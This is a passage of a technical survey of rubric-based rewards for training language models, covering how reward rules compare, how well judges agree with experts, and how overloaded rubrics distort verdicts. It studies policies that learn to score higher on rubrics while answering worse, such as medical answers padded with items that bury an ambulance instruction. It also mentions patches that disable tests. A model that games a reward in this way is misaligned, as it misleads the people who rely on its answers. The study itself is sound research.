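Surge AI and Scale AI have published some of the best-known results from rubric rewards. Both companies sell the kind of training data they tested, and Gunjal and colleagues also worked at Scale AI. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Surge AI collection of writing, scheduling and planning tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts shop in which the model handles customer support with 23 software tools. Scale AI's *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues,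 2026) covers tasks with many tool calls. Each run used the share of criteria met as the reward, although Scale AI counted only the essential criteria.

| Training data and policy | Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, Qwen3-4B | about 900 | Criteria met on held-out tasks | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| | | AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| | | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |
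| CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | Held-out tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| | | τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | | Toolathlon (long tool-use tasks) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Scale tool use, Qwen2.5-14B | 3,000 | MCP Atlas, at least half of criteria met | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| | | MCP Atlas, at least three quarters met | 7.7% | 17.3% |

These gains are substantial, and several carry over to tests that other groups wrote. In the ComplexConstraints run, the training tasks were single prompts, yet the score for retaining instructions across a long conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns. The CoreCraft model also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks on all three tries, up from 9.3%.

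A fractional reward raised the all-pass score in every category of AdvancedIF, including complex single prompts (34.1% to 40.1%), so partial credit does not necessarily teach a model to leave tasks unfinished. However, the policy, prompts and rubrics all differed from those in the controlled comparison by He and colleagues, and the smaller model had more room to improve.

None of the three runs shows how well a model would have learned from the same tasks under an all-pass reward. The ComplexConstraints figures come from a single run with one random seed, and Mehta and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the gains. The CoreCraft increase amounts to about 17 more solved tasks on a 150-task test. The CoreCraft researchers leave comparisons with simpler rubrics, synthetic tasks or a less complex simulated business to future work.

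The argument for density is strongest in the ComplexConstraints run, because complete success was probably very rare. The original policy met 57.9% of criteria, and the median task has 19 criteria. If these were independent and equally hard, fewer than one attempt in 30,000 would have met them all. Real criteria vary in difficulty and tend to be met together, so the true rate would be higher, but an all-pass reward would still have given the policy too few successes to learn from easily at the start.

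Dumitru and colleagues similarly claim that without partial credit, most training batches in their run would have had no signal. They also write that over 85% of attempts do not fully solve the task. If every attempt had a 15% chance of success, about 52% of groups of four attempts would contain no success, but only 27% of groups of eight would. Their claim is plausible if successes are concentrated in easy tasks or the groups are small. They could have tested it by recomputing the rewards without partial credit from the verdicts they already had.

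In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of *Rubric-Grounded RL*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that did not come from those documents. This is good evidence that rubric training can teach something general, but, like the companies' work, it leaves open how much partial credit contributed.

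### The case against partial credit

In many tasks, an answer is worth little unless all of it is right. Dumitru and colleagues give an example in which a manager asks for the change in billing complaints between two months, the last login of a particular support agent, and an average customer rating. The model found the agent's login. It then looked up a company's share price while searching for customer ratings, reported a 100% fall in billing complaints although there had been 15 that month, and never found the average rating. A manager who used this answer in a business review would have been worse off than with no answer.

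A fractional reward can still give such an attempt credit for the login. If the other attempts in the group scored lower, training makes the entire attempt more likely, including the false percentage and the search for share prices. Mehta and colleagues, who recommend fractional rewards, acknowledge the risk of crediting confidently wrong answers.

The problem can grow as training continues, because criteria differ in how hard they are to meet. Under a weighted sum with positive weights, the expected reward is

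$$E[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *p* is the probability that the policy meets a criterion and *w* is the criterion's weight. Raising any *p* by ten percentage points adds the same amount per unit of weight, whatever the policy can do elsewhere. Advice to drink enough water may count as much as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital, but the policy can learn the first far more easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument and then tests it by training.

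The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical part of RubricHub with a weighted-sum reward, using three seeds. They measured "coverage", the model's ordinary HealthBench score, and "appropriateness", its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, and in one case the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

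The same judge model scored both measures, so a difference between judges cannot explain the split. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in about 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone does not explain the split either. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric data, without reinforcement learning, raised the model above its starting point.

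This result also casts doubt on the other medical findings, since most of them rely on HealthBench scores that add up points. A model can raise that score by covering more items while giving worse advice on the main question. Li and colleagues used a larger policy and a somewhat different training method, so their model may not have the same fault, but a higher HealthBench score cannot rule it out.

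The damage varies by subject. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, and in dialogue they preferred it more often than not. They disagreed sharply on science. One weak paragraph doesn't ruin a story, and extra material rarely cancels what is good in it, but medical triage and banking have requirements that strengths elsewhere cannot replace.

### What gates and required criteria can repair

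Supporters of rubric rewards can reply that gates and all-or-nothing groups limit this kind of compensation while keeping some partial credit. With such groups, raising the chance of meeting criterion *i* in group *k* changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where *W* is the total weight of a group and the criteria are independent. The product is the chance that the attempt meets everything else in the group.

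In the lease example, the exit date and the notice period form a group worth 7 of the 12 points. Under a weighted sum, a policy that becomes ten percentage points better at stating the notice period gains 0.025 in expected reward. With the group, it gains 0.053 if it already states the date correctly 90% of the time, but only 0.006 if it does so 10% of the time. Grouping therefore helps a capable policy by increasing the reward for completing nearly finished work, but it hinders a policy that usually fails because a first step earns less.

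The medical experiments provide the best evidence for this reply. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that a single rating with the rubric in view worked best. The researchers' full method, which includes the failure clauses, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. With a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness rose from 29.5 to 45.8.

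The method only partly fixes the problem. The smaller policy's appropriateness score stayed well below the original model's 54.1, though the researchers note that the original model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left most requirements unmet. Because the method adds up the group scores, a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. On two science benchmarks, the plain weighted sum did slightly better than the full method (44.7 against 43.9, and 62.9 against 61.1).

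Other forms of the reply have less support. In training on image questions, *V-Rubrics* removes an attempt's credit for both the answer and the positive criteria if the judge confirms a pitfall. This veto is one component of a larger method, so the method's overall performance can't show what the veto contributes. *MetaRubric* (2026) limits the credit for claims that lack supporting evidence and revises the rubric during training. Freezing its criteria and weights lowered its score by 3.17 points on a hard subset of HealthBench, which supports revising rubrics but doesn't isolate the effect of the credit limit.

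Mehta and colleagues propose dividing criteria into required, bonus and penalty items:

$$r = \text{share of required met} + \alpha \times \text{share of bonus met} - \beta \times \text{share of penalties incurred}$$

The word "required" is misleading here because missing a required criterion only lowers the first term, and a large *α* would let bonus items make up the loss. In the ComplexConstraints run, every criterion was required and both *α* and *β* were zero, so it tested an ordinary fractional reward.

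### Other causes of the same gains

Several other choices can affect the outcome of rubric training as much as the reward rule does. Each row below comes from an experiment that varied one of these choices. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the experiments used different policies, prompts and judges.

| What changed | Comparison | HealthBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in training | 7B model against 235B model | 60.3 to 66.4 | Li and colleagues |
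| Policy | 4B model against 14B model | 60.3 to 66.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Information for the rubric's author | Without against with a reference answer | 32.4 to 35.9 | Gunjal and colleagues |
| Specificity | Generic criteria against criteria for each question | 47.8 to 50.5 | *APTER* |
| Number of criteria | Essential criteria only against all | 34.9 to 37.2 | Gunjal and colleagues |

The number of criteria has the smallest effect in the table, but one comparison from one paper is not enough to establish a general ranking. A team that introduces longer rubrics, a newer rubric author and a stronger judge at the same time could easily credit density with gains that came from the other two changes.

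*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rubrics from different sources while keeping the starting model, the training algorithm and the form of the reward the same. One source was the benchmarks' own evaluation criteria. The researchers conclude that such rubrics can match the test exactly and still work poorly for training, for instance because they are too coarse or cover too little.

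Task difficulty is harder to separate from density, because it determines how much partial credit can contribute. Surge AI's task writers test tasks against leading models and adjust the difficulty until the models sometimes succeed, which makes any reward more informative, including an all-pass reward. He et al. began with a policy that often met every criterion, while the ComplexConstraints policy almost certainly did so very rarely. Each project found that its own reward worked, and both could be right for their starting points. Settling the question would require training the same initial policy on the same set of tasks with the same judge, using all-pass, fractional and gated rewards at several levels of difficulty, and comparing the results on a final test that does not favour any of the three rules.

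## How consistently do judges apply rubrics, and what is harder on frontier tasks?

All-pass, fractional and gated rewards combine the same verdicts in different ways, so they all depend on how well the judge decides whether an attempt meets a criterion. *Judge consistency* is how closely verdicts match when a developer repeats the judging, rewords the request or switches to another judge. *Expert agreement* is how closely the verdicts match those of qualified people. A developer has to measure both, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

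### Measuring consistency

The most direct measure of a judge's consistency is how often its verdict changes when it grades the same attempt again. If the judge marks a criterion as met with probability *q*, two gradings disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 18% of the time when *q* is 0.9 and 50% when *q* is 0.5.

Developers can allow for flips by asking for each verdict more than once. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) show the judge only the response and a single self-contained criterion, and collect three verdicts on each combination. When they test rubric scores against human preferences, they exclude pairs of responses whose scores differ by 0.10 or less, because inconsistent verdicts could produce a gap that small.

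A low flip rate can reflect the judge's settings. Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Repeated verdicts then nearly always match, even on criteria where a slightly different request would have changed the answer. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the temperature at zero and ask the judge the same question in six paraphrases. If all six verdicts agree, the judgment is stable, but if they split evenly, the verdict depends on the wording. They argue that judges are more certain about format than about tone or helpfulness.

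In their example, an anxious person asks how to handle an interview. One reply is warm and practical, and the other gives correct steps in a dismissive tone. People prefer the warm reply, but the judge credits the dismissive one with empathy and so gives it four of the five criteria, compared with three for the warm one. If a training group contained only these two replies, that one doubtful verdict would make the model more likely to produce the dismissive reply.

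The judge's instructions can have large effects too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which has 2,458 criteria, each paired with a human verdict and a model's output, either a research report or a coding agent's transcript. Telling the judge to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score as a judge of the coding transcripts by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These comparisons used a fifth of the benchmark, including about 170 coding criteria, so differences of a few points may be chance. The larger differences suggest that a prompt tuned for one judge may not suit another.

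Switching judges changes the verdicts even when the overall scores are similar. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, two judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. On the transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude was strict. A new judge could therefore reward different attempts even if it were as accurate as the old one.

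### Measuring agreement with experts

Raw agreement is easy to misread when most verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge and an expert each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 88 of them. Those totals allow only one table:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 88% sounds high, but two people who each passed 90% of items at random would often agree by luck. Both would pass an item 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time, which makes 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieve:

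$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

*F1* combines two shares: how many of the judge's passes the expert also passes (precision), and how many of the expert's passes the judge finds (recall). Both are 84 out of 90 here, so F1 is 0.93. *Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success on items the expert passes (84 of 90) and items the expert fails (4 of 10). Comparing this judge with one that passes everything shows how the measures differ:

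| Measure | This judge | A judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 90% |
| F1 for passes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0 |

The judge that passes everything does best on the first two measures, although it would give every attempt the same reward. Balanced accuracy and kappa show this problem, as well as the weakness of the first judge, which misses six of the ten failures.

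He et al. used F1 to evaluate the judge that supplied the rewards in their instruction-following experiments. Their fine-tuned judge scored 0.728, compared with 0.515 for an untrained one. This is a large improvement, but the absolute scores mean little without knowing what share of the criteria the responses met. If responses met half of them and F1 treated a pass as the positive class, a judge that passed every criterion would score 0.667.

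Kappa has the opposite weakness and can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very common. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, would be 0.85 for the table above. If researchers publish the full table of passes and fails, readers can calculate any of these measures.

### How current judges compare with people

Experts also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with people is best compared with people's agreement among themselves. For RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues had two groups label every criterion independently and then rechecked the disagreements. The work took about 500 person-hours, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808.

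The researchers then tested 18 models, each judging one criterion at a time. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of them, averaged over types of criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
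| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Of the judges tested, the best on research reports matches the human score. A different judge is best on coding transcripts, and it comes within about a point of the human score. A judge with an error rate of about 10% still gets about two verdicts wrong on a rubric of 20 criteria.

The human scores depend partly on how the researchers made the answer key. When the two groups agreed, their shared label became the correct answer, even if both were wrong. When they disagreed, one group had to be right and the other wrong, so a 9.6% disagreement rate fixes their average raw accuracy at 95.2%. The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including criteria that called for subjective preferences or combined several conditions. Developers who use unfiltered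 rubrics should expect lower accuracy.

Four other studies allow the same comparison. *BLUEX v2* (2026) grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks replies for undesirable behaviour. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses rubrics to check scientific laws that models propose. *DeepSurvey* (2026) evaluates long survey papers that models write.

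| Study | Kappa, judge and human | Kappa, human and human |
|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In every study, people agreed with each other at least as well as they did with the judge, but the difference was usually small. The samples were also small, with 200 verdicts in *BLUEX v2* and 90 labelled items in *EUDAIMONIA*. In the exam study, where the difference was largest, the judge mostly erred by giving credit that the human reviewers withheld.

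A judge can agree well with humans on average and still apply one criterion badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The seven criteria include whether a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to help. Average kappa against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini, while kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A reward that gives the weakest criterion a large weight can therefore be unreliable even when average agreement is acceptable.

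### When a consistent judge is wrong

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, voting improved the scores, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes.

Researchers need to know that human ratings are stable before they can blame a judge for disagreeing with them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two locally run judges with nine people. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so differences among them are unlikely to explain any large disagreement with the judges.

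In a Meta study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), judges gave consistent verdicts that may be wrong. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from each of a set of computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked to choose the better section, the judge preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. Judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position can't explain the result. When the judge scored the sections against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped generate, the model's version won every time.

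The rubric made the judge's preference uniform without bringing it closer to the experts' writing. Its criteria listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so a section that summarized the whole paper met more of them than an original whose author had deliberately left things out. The judge could have applied every criterion correctly and still ranked the sections wrongly, because the criteria rewarded coverage.

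Meta's researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the human originals scored higher. On five papers held out of the revision, the model had led the human author by an average of 4.2 points, but under the revised rubrics the human author led by 2.76. The revised rubrics rewarded careful selection and a focus on the section's own purpose. The team produced three sets of rubrics this way, each aimed at the faults of a different version of its own model. But with GPT-5.6 as judge, the second set still scored eight of the ten models in the comparison above the human originals.

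The study assumes that the published sections are better. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a report on the September blog post in which Meta first described the work, counts 38 human judgments. All of them compared Meta's trained models with the same models before training, so they don't show whether experts would have preferred the published sections to the models' versions.

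Other evidence is mixed on whether a judge's one-sided preference is wrong. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) describes a comparison of 134 human peer reviews with reviews that Claude Opus wrote for the same papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the model's review in every pair. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the model's review 87% of the time, which is 26 of 30 judgments if each editor ranked all ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that a completely one-sided judge can be mostly right. In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer blindly compared human text with a model's rewrites and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 5%. To know whether a judge's one-sided preference is right, a developer needs expert verdicts on the same texts.

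### Why frontier tasks are harder to judge

A *frontier task* is one that the strongest current models only sometimes complete. On a June 2026 leaderboard for Surge AI's ComplexConstraints, the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. The judge is also a language model, so it may have the same weaknesses that make a task hard for the policy.

*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, lists difficulty with prompts that the judge can't solve as one of the known biases of model judges. How much this matters depends on the criterion. In the lease example, "gives the early-exit fee as £18,000" only requires the judge to find a number, while "calculates the early-exit fee correctly" requires it to read the lease and do the calculation. Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the answer into factual criteria so that the judge can check it without recalling it. This works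 only if the rubric's author knows the answer. On a frontier task the author may be wrong too, and a judge that follows the rubric faithfully will then penalise correct attempts.

Some criteria are hard to verify even when they are specific. On RuVerBench's research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 when judging criteria about format but 86.4 on those about reasoning and conditions. Format criteria mostly concern the surface of the report, but the judge has to follow the argument to check the others.

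#### Evidence across a long transcript

Agents' work is often much longer than a single answer. The research reports in RuVerBench average about 7,100 tokens, and the coding transcripts average about 49,400. A transcript records tool calls, failed attempts, edits and repairs, and a later action may undo an earlier one. To verify that an agent always followed a project rule, the judge has to check every relevant action. If a transcript contained 50 such actions and the judge independently assessed each one correctly 99% of the time, it would assess all 50 correctly only about 61% of the time.

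Peng and colleagues give a condensed example from a coding session. The assistant has a hidden instruction to keep certain keys secret and not to mention the rule. When the user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The refusal fails this criterion because it reveals the rule. The judge passes it anyway because the assistant protected the key, which was the most prominent good behaviour but not the one the criterion covers.

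Every judge in the table above except the weakest scored lower on coding transcripts than on research reports. Qwen3.5-27B lost almost 16 points, while GPT-5.4 lost two. Length is a plausible cause, but the two sets also differ in subject and kinds of criteria, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Scores varied especially widely across judges on criteria about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 on these criteria and 87.8 on those about planning. Asking for several verdicts in one call also reduced accuracy much more on the transcripts than on the reports.

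#### Several valid solutions

A difficult task may have several good solutions, and the rubric's author may have thought of only one. Peng and colleagues examined wrong verdicts and found two main types of mistake. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes added requirements that were not in the criterion, such as particular wording. The second mistake penalises attempts that take an unexpected approach.

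The same problem arises in software repair when patches are graded against a reference solution. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in the Scale AI study *Agentic Rubrics*, note that a correct patch can score poorly because it fixes the bug differently from the reference patch. A rubric can avoid this by describing what the repaired software must do, but its author can also write one particular fix into the criteria. The researchers examined rubrics' objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They judged 54% of the objections useful because they identified problems such as an untreated root cause or a missed edge case. The other 46% had little value, in some cases because the rubric over-specified the fix.

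#### Disagreement among experts

Experts may also disagree about whether an attempt meets a criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compare judges with clinical and other experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is much easier, because any verdict does so when experts split on a yes-or-no question.

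Disagreement is greater when people lack a common definition. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people labelled texts as "AI slop" or not. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, and AC1 from 0.12 to 0.42. No judge could agree closely with all of them, and training on one judge's verdicts would teach the policy one interpretation of "slop". A criterion about repeated phrases or excessive length would be easier to apply but might miss some of what readers dislike.

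### Reference answers, repositories and tools

A developer can make frontier tasks easier to judge by giving the judge or the rubric's author more information. A reference answer lets the judge compare an attempt with a known solution. This comparison improved training in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiments. The benefit is probably smaller when good attempts differ widely from the reference.

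Agentic Rubrics instead gives the information to the agent that writes the rubric. The agent receives a description of a software bug and explores the repository. It then writes weighted criteria in four groups: whether the patch changes the right files, meets the stated requirements, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and is likely to run. A separate judge reads each patch and marks every criterion pass or fail without running any code.

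Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on 500 software problems. Two models each wrote 16 patches per problem, and each selection method had to choose the best one. The table shows how often the chosen patch solved the problem. The lower three rows are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Selection method | Patches from Qwen3-32B | Patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
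| Rubric from an agent that explored the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Rubric from the problem description alone | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Model that classifies the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Similarity to a reference patch from an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |

The value of exploring the repository depended on the source of the patches. For patches from Qwen3-32B, a rubric without repository access did slightly worse than direct classification, so exploration accounts for the rubric's whole advantage. For patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B, exploration contributed 1.4 of the 4 points, and written criteria helped even without it.

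The rubric scores also had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the tests, which means that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. This is useful for ranking patches, but the tests are an imperfect standard, since some rubric objections to passing patches were useful. The experiment used the scores to select among finished patches and did not train a policy on them.

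In Agentic Rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues report that a lightweight judge performed nearly as well as a frontier model once the rubric existed. Weaker judges fell far behind on coding in RuVerBench, but they had a different job. The Agentic Rubrics judge reads a patch against criteria that already contain what the agent learned from the repository, whereas the RuVerBench judge has to find the evidence in a transcript of almost 50,000 tokens. A lightweight judge may therefore be enough to grade a short final product against a well-informed rubric, but checking the process that led to it still requires a strong judge.

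Tools can also replace some of the judge's verdicts. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this while generating practice conversations for a coding model. They kept a conversation only if a weak model usually failed the task and a strong one usually succeeded, which they checked by running both models' code. In a second version, a judge compared the code with the known solution instead. The trained model averaged 34.0 on three coding benchmarks with the first set and 25.0 with the second, up from 21.0 before training. Using the judge removed most of the improvement, even though it had a reference solution and apparently affected only the choice of training tasks, with rewards still coming from running code.

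A tool could look up the clauses the lease memo cites and recalculate the exit fee. The judge would still have to use the lawyer's criteria to decide whether the advice serves the baker well.

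## Why does an overloaded rubric make verdicts less consistent?

The way the lawyer writes her criteria affects how well a judge can apply them. A rubric is *overloaded* when a criterion bundles several requirements, when criteria overlap or conflict, or when the list is too long to apply reliably. Two careful judges can then understand a memo equally well and still return different verdicts.

### Several requirements in one criterion

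Suppose a company sold goods under separate contracts to a builder and a householder, who both paid late, and it wants to know whether it can charge interest. The British statute, the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998, covers contracts between businesses, so it applies to the builder's contract but not the householder's. A lawyer writes a single criterion for the memo of advice: "Names the right statute, applies it correctly to both contracts and flags the deadline for a claim."

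Memo E names the Act and reaches the right conclusion on each contract, but never mentions the deadline. One judge reads the "and" in the criterion strictly and fails the memo. Another decides that the memo answers the client's question and that the deadline is a minor detail, so passes it. The judges agree on what the memo contains and disagree only about how much of the criterion it must meet to pass.

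Such near misses are common on hard tasks. If a policy meets each of three independent requirements 70% of the time, 44% of its attempts meet exactly two. If half the judges would pass those attempts and half would fail them, two judges picked at random would disagree on half of them, or 22% of all attempts.

Splitting the criterion into three removes the dispute because neither judge has anything left to interpret. Memo E names the right statute and applies it correctly to both contracts but doesn't flag the deadline, so it meets two of the three criteria and earns two thirds of the credit instead of all or none.

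The lawyer could also settle the matter by adding "pass only if the memo does all three". Both judges would then fail memo E, but the criterion would have the drawbacks of an all-pass reward. Memo E would get the same 0 as a blank page, and a faultless memo could lose all of its credit if the judge made one mistake.

### Splitting too far

"Applies it correctly to both contracts" still contains two requirements, so the lawyer might split it again, making four criteria. She could then split each of those into a mention and its correctness, starting with "mentions a statute" and "the statute is the 1998 Act". Memo F cites the Consumer Rights Act 2015, gets the two contracts the wrong way round and gives a deadline two years too late. Memo G names the 1998 Act but covers nothing else.

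| Rubric | Memo E (all but the deadline) | Memo F (everything wrong) | Memo G (statute only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bundled criterion | 0 or 1, depending on the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Four criteria, one for each requirement | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Eight criteria, with mentions separate from correctness | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The eight-part rubric is more consistent than the bundled criterion, but it rewards the wrong memo. All judges could agree on all eight verdicts for memo F, and it would still earn half marks for advice that is entirely wrong. It would also overtake memo G, which at least points the client to the right law. If a training group contained only these two memos, training would make memo F more likely.

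Mehta and colleagues argue that criteria should be split only down to the smallest unit that still means something, a stopping point they call "maximum viable atomicity". The standard advice is to make each criterion atomic, meaning that it tests one thing, but they argue that following this literally degrades the reward. "Names the right statute" is a meaningful unit, because a memo that does only this still helps the client. "Mentions a statute" is too small, because a memo can satisfy it and leave the client worse off. They warn that training on such fragments favours responses that are "confidently wrong in superficially similar ways".

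A criterion can also be narrow because it tests the user's literal request instead of their goal. Surge AI gives the example of a user who wants to extract file extensions and asks how to get the last three characters of each filename. The criterion "Returns the last three characters" tests one thing, and judges would easily agree on it. But it rewards an answer that fails on ".jpeg" and ".c", and penalises one that correctly splits the name at the final dot.

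Mehta and colleagues argue from their experience of writing rubrics. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) provide indirect experimental support in *EvoLM*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to write both rubrics and answers. A small judge (1.7 billion parameters) scored pairs of answers in which one was presumably better, for instance because it came from a later stage of training. A rubric earned more reward the further it moved the two scores apart. During training, the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters, while the number of criteria stayed at about three or four. In some subjects, the model briefly split constraints into many small items, then merged them into fewer, fuller ones.

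The merged criteria named exact things to check. In constrained writing, for example, they turned formatting and keyword requirements into explicit counts. Combining requirements may therefore do little harm when each one is concrete. But the experiment rewarded rubrics for helping one judge tell answers apart, so it doesn't show that two judges would agree on the merged criteria.

### Yes-or-no questions and rating scales

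A rating scale can also hide several criteria in a single score. "Rate the legal analysis from 1 to 5" leaves each judge to decide which strengths earn a 4. CheckEval, an evaluation method by Lee and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions instead. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), the method breaks broad criteria into questions, adds variations and filters the results. Shan and Shao cite it as evidence that this kind of checklist makes judges more reliable and robust.

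Other groups' results are less uniform. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to rank, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the answer that people preferred in 38.8% of pairs without a rubric, and in 53.8% with questions generated by the CheckEval method. Because the baseline had no criteria at all, the content of the questions could explain the gain as easily as their yes-or-no form. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists brought two judges, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-8B, closer to human labels but moved a third, Qwen2.5-7B, further away.

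In *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, and 38–58% of the time on four criteria scored on rating scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness.

Most of the mismatches on the scales were small, although the scales look much worse. The judge came within one step of the reference label 85–93% of the time, and a one-step error changes the reward by only part of the criterion's weight. Suppose a scale has five levels, and the judge is right half of the time, one step off 40% of the time and two steps off 10% of the time. The average error is then 15% of the criterion's weight (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5). A yes-or-no verdict that is wrong 13% of the time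 has an average error of 13%, because each mistake changes the reward by the full weight. Rao and Callison-Burch caution against ranking the forms on this evidence, since one factual criterion can't represent all yes-or-no questions.

### Criteria that overlap or conflict

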